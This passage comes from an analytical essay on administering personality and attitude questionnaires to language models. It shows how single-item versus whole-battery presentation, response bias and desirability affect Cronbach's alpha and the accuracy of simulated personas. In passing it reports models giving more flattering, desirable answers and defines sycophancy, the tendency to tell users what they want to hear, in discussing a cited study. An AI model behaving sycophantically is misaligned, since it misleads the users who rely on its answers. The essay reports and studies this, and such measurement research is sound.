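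The human percentages come from people who disagree, whereas a single model with a fixed prompt is closer to one respondent. Kang suggests combining several personas or models to create similar disagreement, with the same mix in both orders. If the mix changed with the order, the combined answers could violate the equality even though every persona satisfied it. Violations in opposite directions could also cancel out across personas, so each persona's results are also needed.

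## Why do jointly administered items look more consistent?

If all k items of a trait have the same variance, the formula for Cronbach's alpha simplifies to

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two items after rescoring. Only the number of items and their correlations matter. If every answer moved halfway towards its item's mean, alpha would stay the same.

With language models, the completed questionnaires used to compute these correlations can come from repeated runs of one prompt, from different personas, or from different models. The meaning of alpha depends on which source is used.

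### Repeated runs of one prompt

If a researcher gives a model the same questionnaire many times, with each item in a fresh context and some randomness in the output, each answer is a separate draw from p(rᵢ | qᵢ). The answers within a run are independent, so the researcher could shuffle one item's answers between runs without losing any information. The expected correlation between items is therefore zero, and so is alpha.

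This is true whatever the items mean. A model could agree with "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" in 90% of runs and disagree with "Don't talk a lot" in 90% of runs. Those answers fit together well, but alpha would still be zero, because the occasional odd answer to one item has no connection to the occasional odd answer to the other. (A small sample can give a different value by chance. With ten items and 30 runs, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.3.)

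In a shared context, earlier answers can influence later ones, so the answers within a run can correlate. Take ten items whose rescored answers are 3 or 4 with equal probability. Each item has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The trait score's standard deviation across runs is 0.5 × √((1 + 9r) / 10), which gives these values:

| Average correlation between items | Alpha | Mean trait score | Standard deviation of the trait score |
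|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.6 between items could arise if the model entered one of two states at the start of each run. In half the runs it would choose 4 on each item with a probability of 89%, and in the other half with a probability of 11%. Across all runs, each item would still get a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time.

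The trait score is much less repeatable in the last row than in the first, even though an alpha of 0.94 is excellent by the usual standards. A single run of the questionnaire would therefore give a less precise estimate of the model's average.

This odd result occurs because alpha measures how well a questionnaire distinguishes between respondents. When the respondents are people, the test is supposed to detect differences in their trait scores. Here the "respondents" are runs of the same model with the same prompt, and the differences between them are noise. A model with a perfectly stable personality would give identical answers in every run, so all variances would be zero and alpha would be undefined. Alpha across repeated runs therefore can't establish that a model has a stable trait.

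### Personas as a source of variation

To get a meaningful alpha from isolated items, researchers have to introduce some difference that all the items share. Let z stand for everything in the prompt that varies between questionnaires, such as the persona or the wording of the instructions. The covariance between the answers to items i and j is

Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) = E[Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ | z)] + Cov(E[rᵢ | z], E[rⱼ | z])

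The first term is the covariance between two items when the persona and the wording are held fixed. It is zero when each item is given in a fresh context, so local independence holds by design. The second term arises because a persona shifts the average answers to both items, as when an outgoing persona raises agreement with every item about parties. Joint administration can add to the first term and may also change the second.

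Serapio-García and colleagues built their 1,250 response sets by combining 50 short biographies, with statements such as "I like to remodel homes", with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale. They used the same 1,250 combinations for every item, so they could match a persona's answers across items that never shared a context.

Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for PaLM 62B, a Google model not trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-trained version of the same size, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Carryover can't explain these high values, so the instruction-trained model must have responded to the biographies, or to the wording around the items, in a similar way on each item.

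Most of the variation in responses probably came from the biographies. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) kept the instructions and scale wording constant because the earlier study had found that changing them made little difference. If so, the 1,250 response sets include 25 near-copies for each biography, and the effective number of respondents is closer to 50. Serapio-García and colleagues considered this variation unsuitable for conventional factor analysis.

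The length of the IPIP-NEO also helps. With its 60 items per trait, an average correlation of only 0.13 gives an alpha of 0.90.

A high alpha also doesn't show that a questionnaire distinguishes between traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo had excellent reliability, and its scores for the same trait on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI correlated at 0.84 on average. But these correlations exceeded those between different traits by only 0.28, less than the minimum of 0.40 that Serapio-García and colleagues required. Its extraversion items correlated with each other, but also with items about other traits.

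### The same personas with and without history

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared alpha under both presentations. They gave three models the BFI-2, a newer, 60-item version of the BFI with 12 items per trait. Each model answered as 100 personas at temperature 0, once with each item in a fresh context and once with the earlier items and answers kept in context.

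The alphas below are averages over the five traits. The correlations follow approximately from the formula with k = 12.

| | Alpha, fresh contexts | Alpha, with history | Average correlation, fresh contexts | Average correlation, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Alpha was higher with history for all three models, but the difference was large only for Llama 2. With 100 personas, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. In the two GPT models, most of the correlation was already there when the items were given one at a time, so it must have come from the personas.

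When Sühr and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at temperature 1, leaving too little variation for a factor analysis. Including the history didn't solve the problem. Carryover can make runs differ consistently only if something else makes them differ first, and if the first answer is always the same, it affects later answers in the same way every time.

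The researchers therefore created a difference themselves by fixing the answer to the first item at one of the five options. They then asked the other 59 items in the same conversation, still without a persona. Alpha was 0.96 for Llama 2, 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for GPT-4. Llama 2's value is higher than the 0.87 that Sühr and colleagues cite for people.

This is the most direct evidence that carryover can produce a high alpha. The prompts described no person, and the only deliberate difference between the questionnaires was the answer to the first item. That item of the BFI-2 is about being outgoing, but the average alpha of 0.96 covers all five traits, so the answer's influence probably went well beyond extraversion. The exact values are less reliable because, with five possible starting answers and a temperature of 0, many of the 100 questionnaires were probably near-copies of each other.

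### Does the added consistency follow the five traits?

If the personas had coherent Big Five profiles, their answers should have the same structure as people's. A component analysis of people's BFI-2 answers produces five groups of items, one for each trait, with the reverse-keyed items pointing in the opposite direction. Sühr and colleagues did not find this structure in any of the models, with or without history. GPT-4 partly separated the positively keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones. Llama 2's answers mostly formed two groups when the researchers fixed only the first answer.

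They then tested how well a single factor explained the items of each trait. Their main measure was the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and which researchers usually want to be at least 0.95. For Llama 2, including the history made the answers correlate much more strongly, raising alpha from 0.85 to 0.94, but a single factor explained them no better. The CFI rose only from 0.47 to 0.49, and the RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which anything above 0.06 is poor, roughly doubled from 0.33 to 0.65.

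Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha isn't meaningful for these models, since alpha assumes a single factor that affects all items equally. By that standard, alpha would be doubtful for people too, because the human CFI for one factor per trait was 0.79, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.78 with history. People and GPT-4 differ more clearly when the analysis divides each trait into three narrower parts, as the designers of the BFI-2 intended. The human CFI then rises to 0.90, while GPT-4's falls to 0.55.

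Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, accept trait scores without a full factor analysis if the scores are reliable, agree across two questionnaires, and correlate with related measures such as aggression or creativity. These checks are useful, but they can't exclude a common influence on all the questionnaires. For example, a persona that makes a model answer more favourably would affect scores on the BFI, the IPIP-NEO and an aggression scale.

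The two studies also report very different alphas, and part of the gap may reflect questionnaire length, as Sühr and colleagues suggest. GPT-3.5's alpha of 0.70 in fresh contexts comes from 12 items per trait. With 60 items per trait and the same average correlation between items, it would be 0.92.

### Response bias can raise alpha without a shared context

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 models as one respondent, with no personas and no earlier answers. Alpha across the models was still between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items.

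Their model of an answer explains how this can happen. Apart from random noise, the rescored answer is θ + b for a positively keyed item and θ − b for a reverse-keyed one, where θ is the trait level and b is the directional response bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between two items is

- Var(θ) + Var(b) if both items have the same keying
- Var(θ) − Var(b) if they have opposite keying

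If all the items on a scale are positively keyed, models that differ only in their tendency to agree will look consistent, because a preference for high or low numbers shifts a model's answers to every item in the same direction.

In this invented ten-item example, trait and bias together account for half of each item's variance in both rows, and noise accounts for the rest.

| Source of the item variance | Alpha, all items positively keyed | Alpha, half reverse-keyed |
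|---|---|---|
| 10% trait, 40% bias | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 40% trait, 10% bias | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With only positively keyed items, alpha can't distinguish the two cases. Reverse-keyed items reveal the difference because, after rescoring, bias shifts their scores in the opposite direction from those of positively keyed items. Alpha can even become negative if there is enough bias and little trait variance, since a balanced scale of ten items has 25 pairs with opposite keying and only 20 with the same keying.

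The real data follow this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues used 29 measures, five for the Big Five traits and 24 for attitudes to risk, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For the models, the share of reverse-keyed items in a measure correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −0.41 for people. On one balanced task, the models' alpha was −0.52.

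The earlier estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people, comes from the same equations. If ρ is the correlation between the average answers to positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, before rescoring, then

share of variance due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For extraversion, ρ was 0.81 across the models, which gives about 90%. For neuroticism in people it was −0.82, which gives 9%.

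This share describes differences between respondents. If all 56 models had the same highly agreeable personality, the trait would hardly vary, and even a small bias could account for most of the variation. A shared personality doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the models' trait estimates were near the midpoint of the scale, and a strong shared personality would have moved them away from it.

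Meyer and colleagues checked whether the link between keying and consistency depended on the method. They presented items with or without the preceding ones, generated answers or read off their probabilities, and reversed the answer scale. In some conditions, they filled the history with real people's answers. Across ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Small and large models gave similar results, and for the Big Five, dropping reverse-keyed items with negations made almost no difference.

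Fresh contexts prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones, but response bias can still make the answers look falsely consistent. Keeping the conversation history didn't remove this effect either. These checks cover only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, because the researchers tested the ten proprietary models only in fresh contexts. On average, the proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than the average person.

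Sühr and colleagues found a similar bias in older models. On a 50-item questionnaire, they subtracted the average rescored answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to positively keyed items. The difference was about zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the notation above, this difference is 2b, so b was between 0.3 and 0.75 points for the models.

### Why balanced keying leaves desirability in the score

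From the average answers to positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, R₊ and R₋ (before rescoring), Meyer and colleagues estimate

trait = 3 + (R₊ − R₋) / 2

bias = (R₊ + R₋) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model answers 3 to both "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Don't talk a lot". The table shows how the estimates change when its answers change.

| Change in the model | "Talk to a lot of people" | "Don't talk a lot" | Trait | Bias |
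|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agrees more with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gives more desirable answers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Answers as a more outgoing person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Meyer and colleagues point out that the equations count desirability as trait because the last two rows are identical. They conclude that bias accounts for most of the differences between models, but this bias does not include desirability, which is part of the small remainder.

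This fits GPT-4's batch-size shift, which a mix of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items did not remove.

Desirability can also raise alpha on a balanced scale. If some runs or personas give more flattering answers than others, the rescored items of a trait will rise and fall together. Scores on different traits would also correlate, since desirability shifts all five. This could be one reason GPT-3.5 separated the traits poorly and Sühr and colleagues didn't find five factors, although neither study tested desirability as the cause.

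### Simulated people with unusually tidy answers

High consistency can also come from the task. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models used each of 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 Big Five items to predict their answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, coping and anxiety. Alpha averaged 0.87 in the models' predictions and 0.75 in the participants' own answers, and was higher for the models on 16 of 18 scales.

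The simulated correlations between scales were also stronger than the human ones in all the models tested. Gemini 2.5 had the same slope, 1.42, when it answered each new item in a separate prompt, so joint administration didn't cause the exaggeration, at least in that model. The separate prompts all contained the same 20 answers, which gave the predictions a common source.

The check is less informative about alpha. For the single-question condition, *From Five Dimensions to Many* reports only the slope, and only for Gemini 2.5. The slope describes correlations between questionnaires. The standard prompt seems to have contained one target questionnaire at a time, so carryover would mostly affect items within the same questionnaire. It could therefore have raised alpha without changing the slope much.

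The researchers attribute the stronger correlations to missing noise, since a model that works from a fixed profile doesn't make the random errors that people make. The study offers three pieces of evidence for this:

- After a standard correction for unreliability in the human data, the models' slopes were close to 1.
- Adding random noise to the predictions of a linear regression lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12.
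- The 309 participants who had taken enough time over their answers showed stronger correlations than the full sample, with a slope of 1.08.

Noise is probably part of the explanation, but the regression result also suggests a simpler one. An ordinary regression uses no knowledge of psychology, yet it exaggerated the correlations because its predictions leave out any variation that the 20 answers can't predict. Suppose resilience correlates at 0.30 with extraversion and at 0.60 with the Big Five answers combined. The regression's predictions of resilience will then correlate with extraversion at 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

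Such a prediction leaves out real differences between people as well as errors. Two participants with the same Big Five answers may cope with stress very differently, but a model given only those answers has no basis for telling them apart. The result for attentive participants also suggests that carelessness is not the main cause. If it were, removing the hasty answers should have brought the slope closer to Gemini's 1.42 than the observed 1.08.

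### The same alpha with a narrower range of answers

Alpha can also look normal when the simulated answers are clearly unrealistic. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared real and simulated answers to questionnaires about PCs and mobile devices. The simulated alpha was about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human value, but the item and total-score variances were only about 41–51% of the human values. Alpha depends on the ratio between these variances, so it hardly changed when both shrank by similar proportions.

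The missing variation included people who chose the lowest answer for every PC item. Of 374 human respondents who hadn't used the internet in the past month, 69% answered this way. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* also tested 25 personas described as not having used the internet in that period, and none of them did. These personas gave the lowest answer to 17% of the PC items, compared with 78% for the 374 human respondents.

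*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, recommends checking item variances alongside alpha. Strong correlations with unusually small variances suggest that a model is producing stereotypes, in which a persona's answers fit together better than a real person's would.

### Does the consistency appear outside the questionnaire?

If a trait explains why a model's answers agree, it should also influence the model's responses in other situations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested this by comparing models' answers to the BFI and a values questionnaire with the probabilities the models assigned to responses in everyday scenarios. In the scenarios, responses that expressed the same trait or value varied almost as much as randomly grouped ones. When the researchers replaced the models' probabilities with human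 similarity ratings, some of the expected structure in the values reappeared, so the scenarios don't fully explain why it was missing. The paper suggests that models may answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise the wording.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* examined whether models behave as they describe themselves, with the questionnaire and the task given either in one session or in separate ones. Agreement was weaker across sessions, but the size of the drop depended on the task. The link between self-description and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but barely changed for a test of implicit associations or for whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. Carryover within a session may fully explain a link that disappears when the sessions are separated, but it can't explain one that persists.

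## Which presentation gives the more accurate scores?

To judge whether a score is accurate, researchers need something to compare it with. When a model answers as a particular person, they can check its answers against the ones that person gave. For a model's default profile, nobody knows the right answer to an item like "Am the life of the party", so researchers have to check the profile against the model's behaviour in other tasks.

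Even a real person's answers are an imperfect standard for judging a model's scores. People usually fill in a whole questionnaire in one sitting, so their answers include any effect of earlier answers on later ones. A model given the whole questionnaire at once could match them better simply because it answers under similar conditions.

### Errors for individuals and errors for groups

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between each prediction and the answer it should have matched:

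MAE = (|prediction₁ − answer₁| + … + |predictionₙ − answerₙ|) / n

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions of answers without regard to who gave which answer. For two sets of equal size, researchers can calculate it by sorting each set from lowest to highest, pairing the values in order, and averaging the distances within the pairs.

Suppose four people rate their feelings towards a group at 20, 40, 60 and 80, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are three invented sets of predictions for them, in the same order:

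| Predictions | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Correlation with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 20 | 20 | undefined |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 0 | −1 |

The last set matches the distribution perfectly but is wrong about every person. It would be good enough for estimating how a population answers, but useless for simulating any one of its members.

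The Wasserstein distance can also improve while the error for individuals stays the same. Suppose two people have the same persona description, and one answered 20 and the other 80. A model that predicts 50 for both has a mean absolute error of 30 and a Wasserstein distance of 30. If it instead predicts 20 for one and 80 for the other, without knowing which is which, it has an equal chance of being right about both people or off by 60 for both. Its expected mean absolute error is still 30, but the Wasserstein distance falls to 0.

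### Ratings by 7,530 Americans

Kreutner and colleagues compared all three presentations using personas based on 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, who had rated 16 parties and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Each persona included the respondent's age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, political views and interest in politics. Running ten open models three times with each presentation produced 10.8 million answers.

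They calculated the mean absolute error over individual answers. For the Wasserstein distance, they divided the respondents by gender, race and ideology, compared the real and simulated answers within each subgroup, and took a weighted average. Lower values are better for both measures in the table.

| Model | MAE, single-item | MAE, sequential | MAE, battery | Wasserstein, single-item | Wasserstein, sequential | Wasserstein, battery |
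|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.87 | 18.23 | 17.67 | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.29 | 17.68 | 17.67 | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18.01 | 17.59 | 17.90 | 15.17 | 14.00 | 14.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.11 | 18.26 | 18.07 | 16.44 | 14.53 | 13.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.87 | 21.01 | 20.88 | 14.11 | 13.62 | 12.90 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.94 | 20.96 | 21.92 | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
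| Qwen3-4B | 20.05 | 19.29 | 20.34 | 15.18 | 13.75 | 15.59 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.23 | 20.98 | 19.72 | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.32 | 24.20 | 22.98 | 15.88 | 13.14 | 13.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.69 | 30.89 | 30.22 | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the battery made the distribution of warmth ratings more realistic, reducing the Wasserstein distance by 8% compared with single items, but it reduced the error for individuals by only 1%, or 0.2 points on a scale of 100. Kreutner and colleagues report that this difference in individual error is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with more than 360,000 answers in each condition, but call it practically marginal. The correlation between the predicted and real ratings was 0.64 in all three presentations.

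The battery had a lower Wasserstein distance than single items for eight of the ten models, all but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Sequential presentation had a lower distance than single items for every model except Gemma-3-4B. Gemma-3-4B did best with single items on both error measures, although its correlation with the real ratings was slightly higher with sequential presentation (0.59) than with single items (0.57). The battery was its worst presentation on all three measures, so a researcher who chose the battery for Gemma-3-4B based on the larger models' results would have lost accuracy.

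A model can do well on one kind of accuracy and poorly on the other. In sequential presentation, Phi-4-mini had the lowest Wasserstein distance in the experiment, 11.69. But its error for individuals was 20.98, well above Llama-3.3-70B's, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.48.

The individual errors probably changed so little partly because the personas limit how far they can fall. People of the same age, income and party still disagree about immigrants or Christians, and the model can't distinguish between them under any presentation. The errors of the three largest models all fall between 17.59 and 18.29 across presentations, as one would expect if they were close to such a limit.

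When Llama-3.3-70B received the whole battery instead of single items, its distributions improved on all 16 questions, five of them significantly. The ratings of gays and lesbians improved most, with a Wasserstein distance 3.82 points lower, and they suggest why the battery helped. Having the other questions and answers in context moved the model's ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many real respondents had placed theirs. Similarly, the models' scores on O'Malley's health questionnaires usually moved closer to the population mean when the prompt contained the whole questionnaire.

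I doubt that these results carry over directly to personality traits. A feeling towards a group is a single rating, whereas a trait score averages several items, so some of the items' errors can cancel. Giving the items together also moved Llama's political ratings towards neutral answers, but it moved GPT-4's trait scores away from the midpoint and towards the desirable end. In both cases, the battery has the advantage of using only about a sixth as many input tokens as single items.

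### Trait scores from a person's own writing

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tests accuracy on a personality questionnaire, using data from 125 Facebook users who had taken a Big Five test and written at least 25 posts. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) read one user's posts and answered the 60 BFI-2 items as that user, either all in one prompt or one per prompt. The researchers also ran both versions without the posts. They compared the models' trait scores with the users' real ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

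Providing the posts seemed to help most when the model received the whole questionnaire:

| Model and trait | Presentation | Error without posts | Error with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreeableness | Battery | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, extraversion | Battery | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | Single-item | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, openness | Single-item | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Llama's error fell by 0.65 points and GPT-4's by only 0.09 on the same trait. But Llama started from a very poor score, and with the posts it did about as well as GPT-4 had done without them. So the larger gain in the battery is at least partly due to how bad the scores were before the model had any text to work with.

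In the condition without posts, the prompt was identical for all 125 users and the temperature was 0, so the model predicted practically the same profile for everyone. The error therefore measures only how far this default profile was from the users' scores. The median user scored 3.75 on agreeableness, and Llama's average error on that trait was 1.33, so its default score must have been either around 2.4 or close to the maximum of 5.

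The error alone doesn't show which. A score close to 5 would fit the finding that models give more desirable answers when they see many items together. In either case, anything that made Llama answer more like an ordinary person would have reduced its error considerably. Another person's Facebook posts might have done that too.

It helps to know how well a researcher could do without a language model. The study's main baseline draws a random score from the distribution in a large internet sample. For agreeableness this baseline has an error of 0.75, so Llama's 0.68 looks like a modest success. But a random draw is a weak competitor. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

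error of a random draw = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

error of always predicting the mean = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

The users' agreeableness scores had a standard deviation of 0.65. The first formula gives 0.73, close to the published 0.75, and the second gives 0.52. Always predicting the average user would thus have beaten both Llama and GPT-4 on agreeableness, with or without the posts. The same estimate is 0.68 for extraversion, well below Mistral's 0.88, and 0.49 for openness, about the same as GPT-4's 0.50. (These estimates assume that the researcher knows the users' average. The average of another sample would do somewhat worse.)

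In some of the study's cases, the posts made no difference or slightly increased the error. For example, with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, Gemma's error on neuroticism was 0.63 without posts and 0.65 with them.

A low average error can also hide a model that predicts nearly the same score for everyone. With single items, GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. GPT-4 would produce this pattern if it rated almost everyone as very open. The average error was low because most of these users were very open, with a median score of 4.25.

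The best evidence for the whole questionnaire is GPT-4's result on agreeableness. Users' posts reduced the error in more than one part of the score range, most clearly for the least agreeable users, whose scores a model can't get right by predicting a typical score. The researchers consider this the most convincing sign that a model had used a person's writing, and they found few others.

Choosing between the two presentations requires comparing their errors once the posts are included, for the same model and trait, rather than how much each improves when posts are added. Even that comparison would not fully isolate the effect of presentation, because the prompts differ in more than the number of items. Only the single-item prompt tells the model to treat the posts as "ground truth" about itself.

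In a further test, the researchers replaced the posts with the user's actual Big Five scores. GPT-4 then reproduced extraversion and neuroticism well for low, middle and high scorers, which shows that it can turn a personality description into suitable answers. They ran this test only with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, reasoning that the model could then express the profile across all the items together. We therefore can't tell from this test whether GPT-4 would have done worse with single items.

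### Fictional characters

Sandhan and colleagues compared single-item with sequential presentation for 32 well-known fictional characters, from works such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo received descriptions and dialogue of each character and answered the 44 BFI items as that character. Accuracy here means agreement with the trait scores that human annotators gave the characters.

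They measured this agreement with mean absolute error and with alignment, which compares the model's profile with the annotators' using the same measure they used to compare profiles across runs. An alignment of 100% is a perfect match. They also included a baseline in which every answer is random.

| | Alignment with annotators | Mean absolute error | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
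| Random answers | 67.4% | 8.21 | 4.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, single-item | 67.9% | 6.94 | 34.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, sequential | 68.7% | 6.45 | 51.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, single-item | 68.6% | 6.67 | 34.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, sequential | 68.9% | 6.42 | 48.1% |

Sequential presentation did better for both models on both measures, and Sandhan and colleagues call the gains notable. The alignment gains averaged 0.54 percentage points, but the best result in the table is only 1.5 points above random answers. Because the alignment measure hardly distinguishes GPT-4-Turbo playing Hermione Granger from random answers, it provides little evidence about which presentation leads the model to play her more accurately.

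The mean absolute error is more informative, although only the comparisons between rows matter, because it can't be in points of the five-point scale, where no error could exceed 4. When the models saw one item at a time, their error was lower than the random baseline's by 1.27 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.54 for GPT-4-Turbo. Keeping the history lowered it by a further 0.49 and 0.25, respectively, so most of the improvement over chance was present with single items.

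Random answers do fairly well because a middling score is rarely completely wrong. Many random picks from 1 to 5 average about 3, so the baseline in effect predicts a middling score for every character on every trait.

Repeatability improved far more than accuracy. With history, the share of items that received the same answer in all three runs rose by 47% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 39% for GPT-4-Turbo, relative to single items, while the errors fell by 7% and 4%. Some of the gain in accuracy could come from the extra repeatability, since less random variation in the answers also means smaller errors. The researchers averaged the trait scores over three runs before comparing them with the annotators' scores, which removes part of this variation. Someone who ran the questionnaire only once might see a larger advantage for sequential presentation.

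This is weak evidence for sequential presentation, because it comes from 32 characters and two models, with no margin of error for the differences. The models' training data also probably included a great deal about these characters. A model may depend more on its earlier answers when it plays an unfamiliar character.

### Repeatable scores that are wrong

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap between repeatability and accuracy can be. They had six models answer as the patients in five published case reports, each of which included the patient's real score on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6. In every condition, one prompt contained all the items of this questionnaire and two others, so the study can't show whether single items would have been more accurate.

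It instead compares two procedures used before the questionnaire. In one experiment the model first described three situations from the patient's life in a single text, and in the other it discussed them with a scripted partner. The scores from the first text and from the early part of the conversation correlated at 0.98 and differed by only 0.08 points on average. Scores were also very stable within each procedure. Across 50 runs with the same persona, 30% of the items received the same answer every time.

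But the scores were much too high:

| Diagnosis in the case report | Patient's score | Average score from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.31 |
| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 5.48 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 5.36 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 4.98 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.92 |

The models scored only the most severe case accurately. The patients' real scores span 2.61 points, while the simulated scores span 0.56. On average, the models overestimated severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores on items about weight and body shape were close to the maximum for every patient, and only those on restricting food differed much between patients. The models can give low scores, since a model playing a healthy young woman scores close to 0 on the same questionnaire, but they seem to lack a representation of a moderately ill patient.

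More text in the context made four of the five models tested this way slightly less accurate. As the conversation went on, their scores rose by another 0.08 to 0.22 points, away from the real scores.

Haase and colleagues also had three models fill in the questionnaires from the patient's perspective, given the patient's account but not the persona description. Their scores averaged 5.15, compared with 5.20 for the models playing the patients. The exaggeration was therefore already present in the account. But the three models also received all the questionnaires in one prompt, so answering many items together may still have added to it.

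### Checking default profiles against behaviour

When a model answers as itself, the best available check on its questionnaire scores is what it writes when nobody is asking about its personality. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* makes this comparison for eight open models. The researchers used 104 messages that people had sent to chatbots or advice columns, each with five pre-written replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well each reply matched their own thinking, and their ratings linked some replies to personality traits or personal values.

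For each model, the researchers calculated the probability of every reply and ranked the traits by the probabilities of the replies linked to them. They then compared this ranking with the ranking of the model's questionnaire scores. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Five personality traits | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.26 | 0.31 |
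| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agree well with each other, but neither is a good guide to which replies the model favours. Even the correlation of 0.26 for the traits may be due to chance. The rank correlation between two random orderings of five traits has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the results for single models, which ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, deserve little attention. Averaging over eight models reduces the standard deviation to about 0.18, if the models are independent, which puts 0.26 only one and a half standard deviations above zero.

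The researchers used the human ratings to check whether the replies measure the same traits as the questionnaires. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, including for people whose data had not been used to link the replies to traits. This connection between scores and replies is weak or missing in the models.

A better objection is that a model might behave differently when it chooses its own words than when a researcher reads off its probabilities for five fixed replies. The five replies were at least plausible. When the researchers ranked them with ten replies that the model had generated itself, the best of the five typically came fourth out of 15. Long replies also have lower probabilities than short ones, whatever they express, but the gap between the two comparisons remained after the researchers corrected for length.

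In the same study, the researchers gave the models personas, such as a young or an old person, and compared the resulting changes in their value profiles with real differences in a large European survey. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average similarity was 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. A persona can therefore make a model's questionnaire answers more accurate without bringing its other behaviour closer to that of the people it represents.

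None of these studies tests whether single-item or joint presentation gives scores that better predict behaviour, and there are reasons to expect either to do better. When the researchers reworded the questionnaire items to make what they measured less obvious, the models' scores agreed better with their replies. If a long battery also makes the purpose of the test more obvious, single items might predict behaviour better. But Meyer and colleagues found that single-item answers depend heavily on a model's preference for one end of the scale, which probably has little to do with how it replies to someone asking for advice.

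*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* comes closest to such a test, but it separated the questionnaire from the behavioural task rather than the items from each other.

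## How can a study separate these effects?

A difference between single-item and battery scores combines several effects. A study can separate them by asking the same item under several conditions that each change one part of the context, but this is hard to do. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) describes software that gives psychological tests to language models and sends each item in its own prompt. The paper calls a fair comparison with a retained chat history "non-trivial".

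No published study appears to have run all six conditions of the design proposed below together, but most of its parts come from existing work. Salecha and colleagues named the test in a prompt with one item, and Sandhan and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with the middle option. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models grade texts in batches, then changed either the other texts or the models' earlier verdicts.

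### One item under six conditions

Suppose the target item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", from the 44-item BFI. Every prompt contains the instructions, the answer scale and the target item. The conditions differ in what else the prompt contains.

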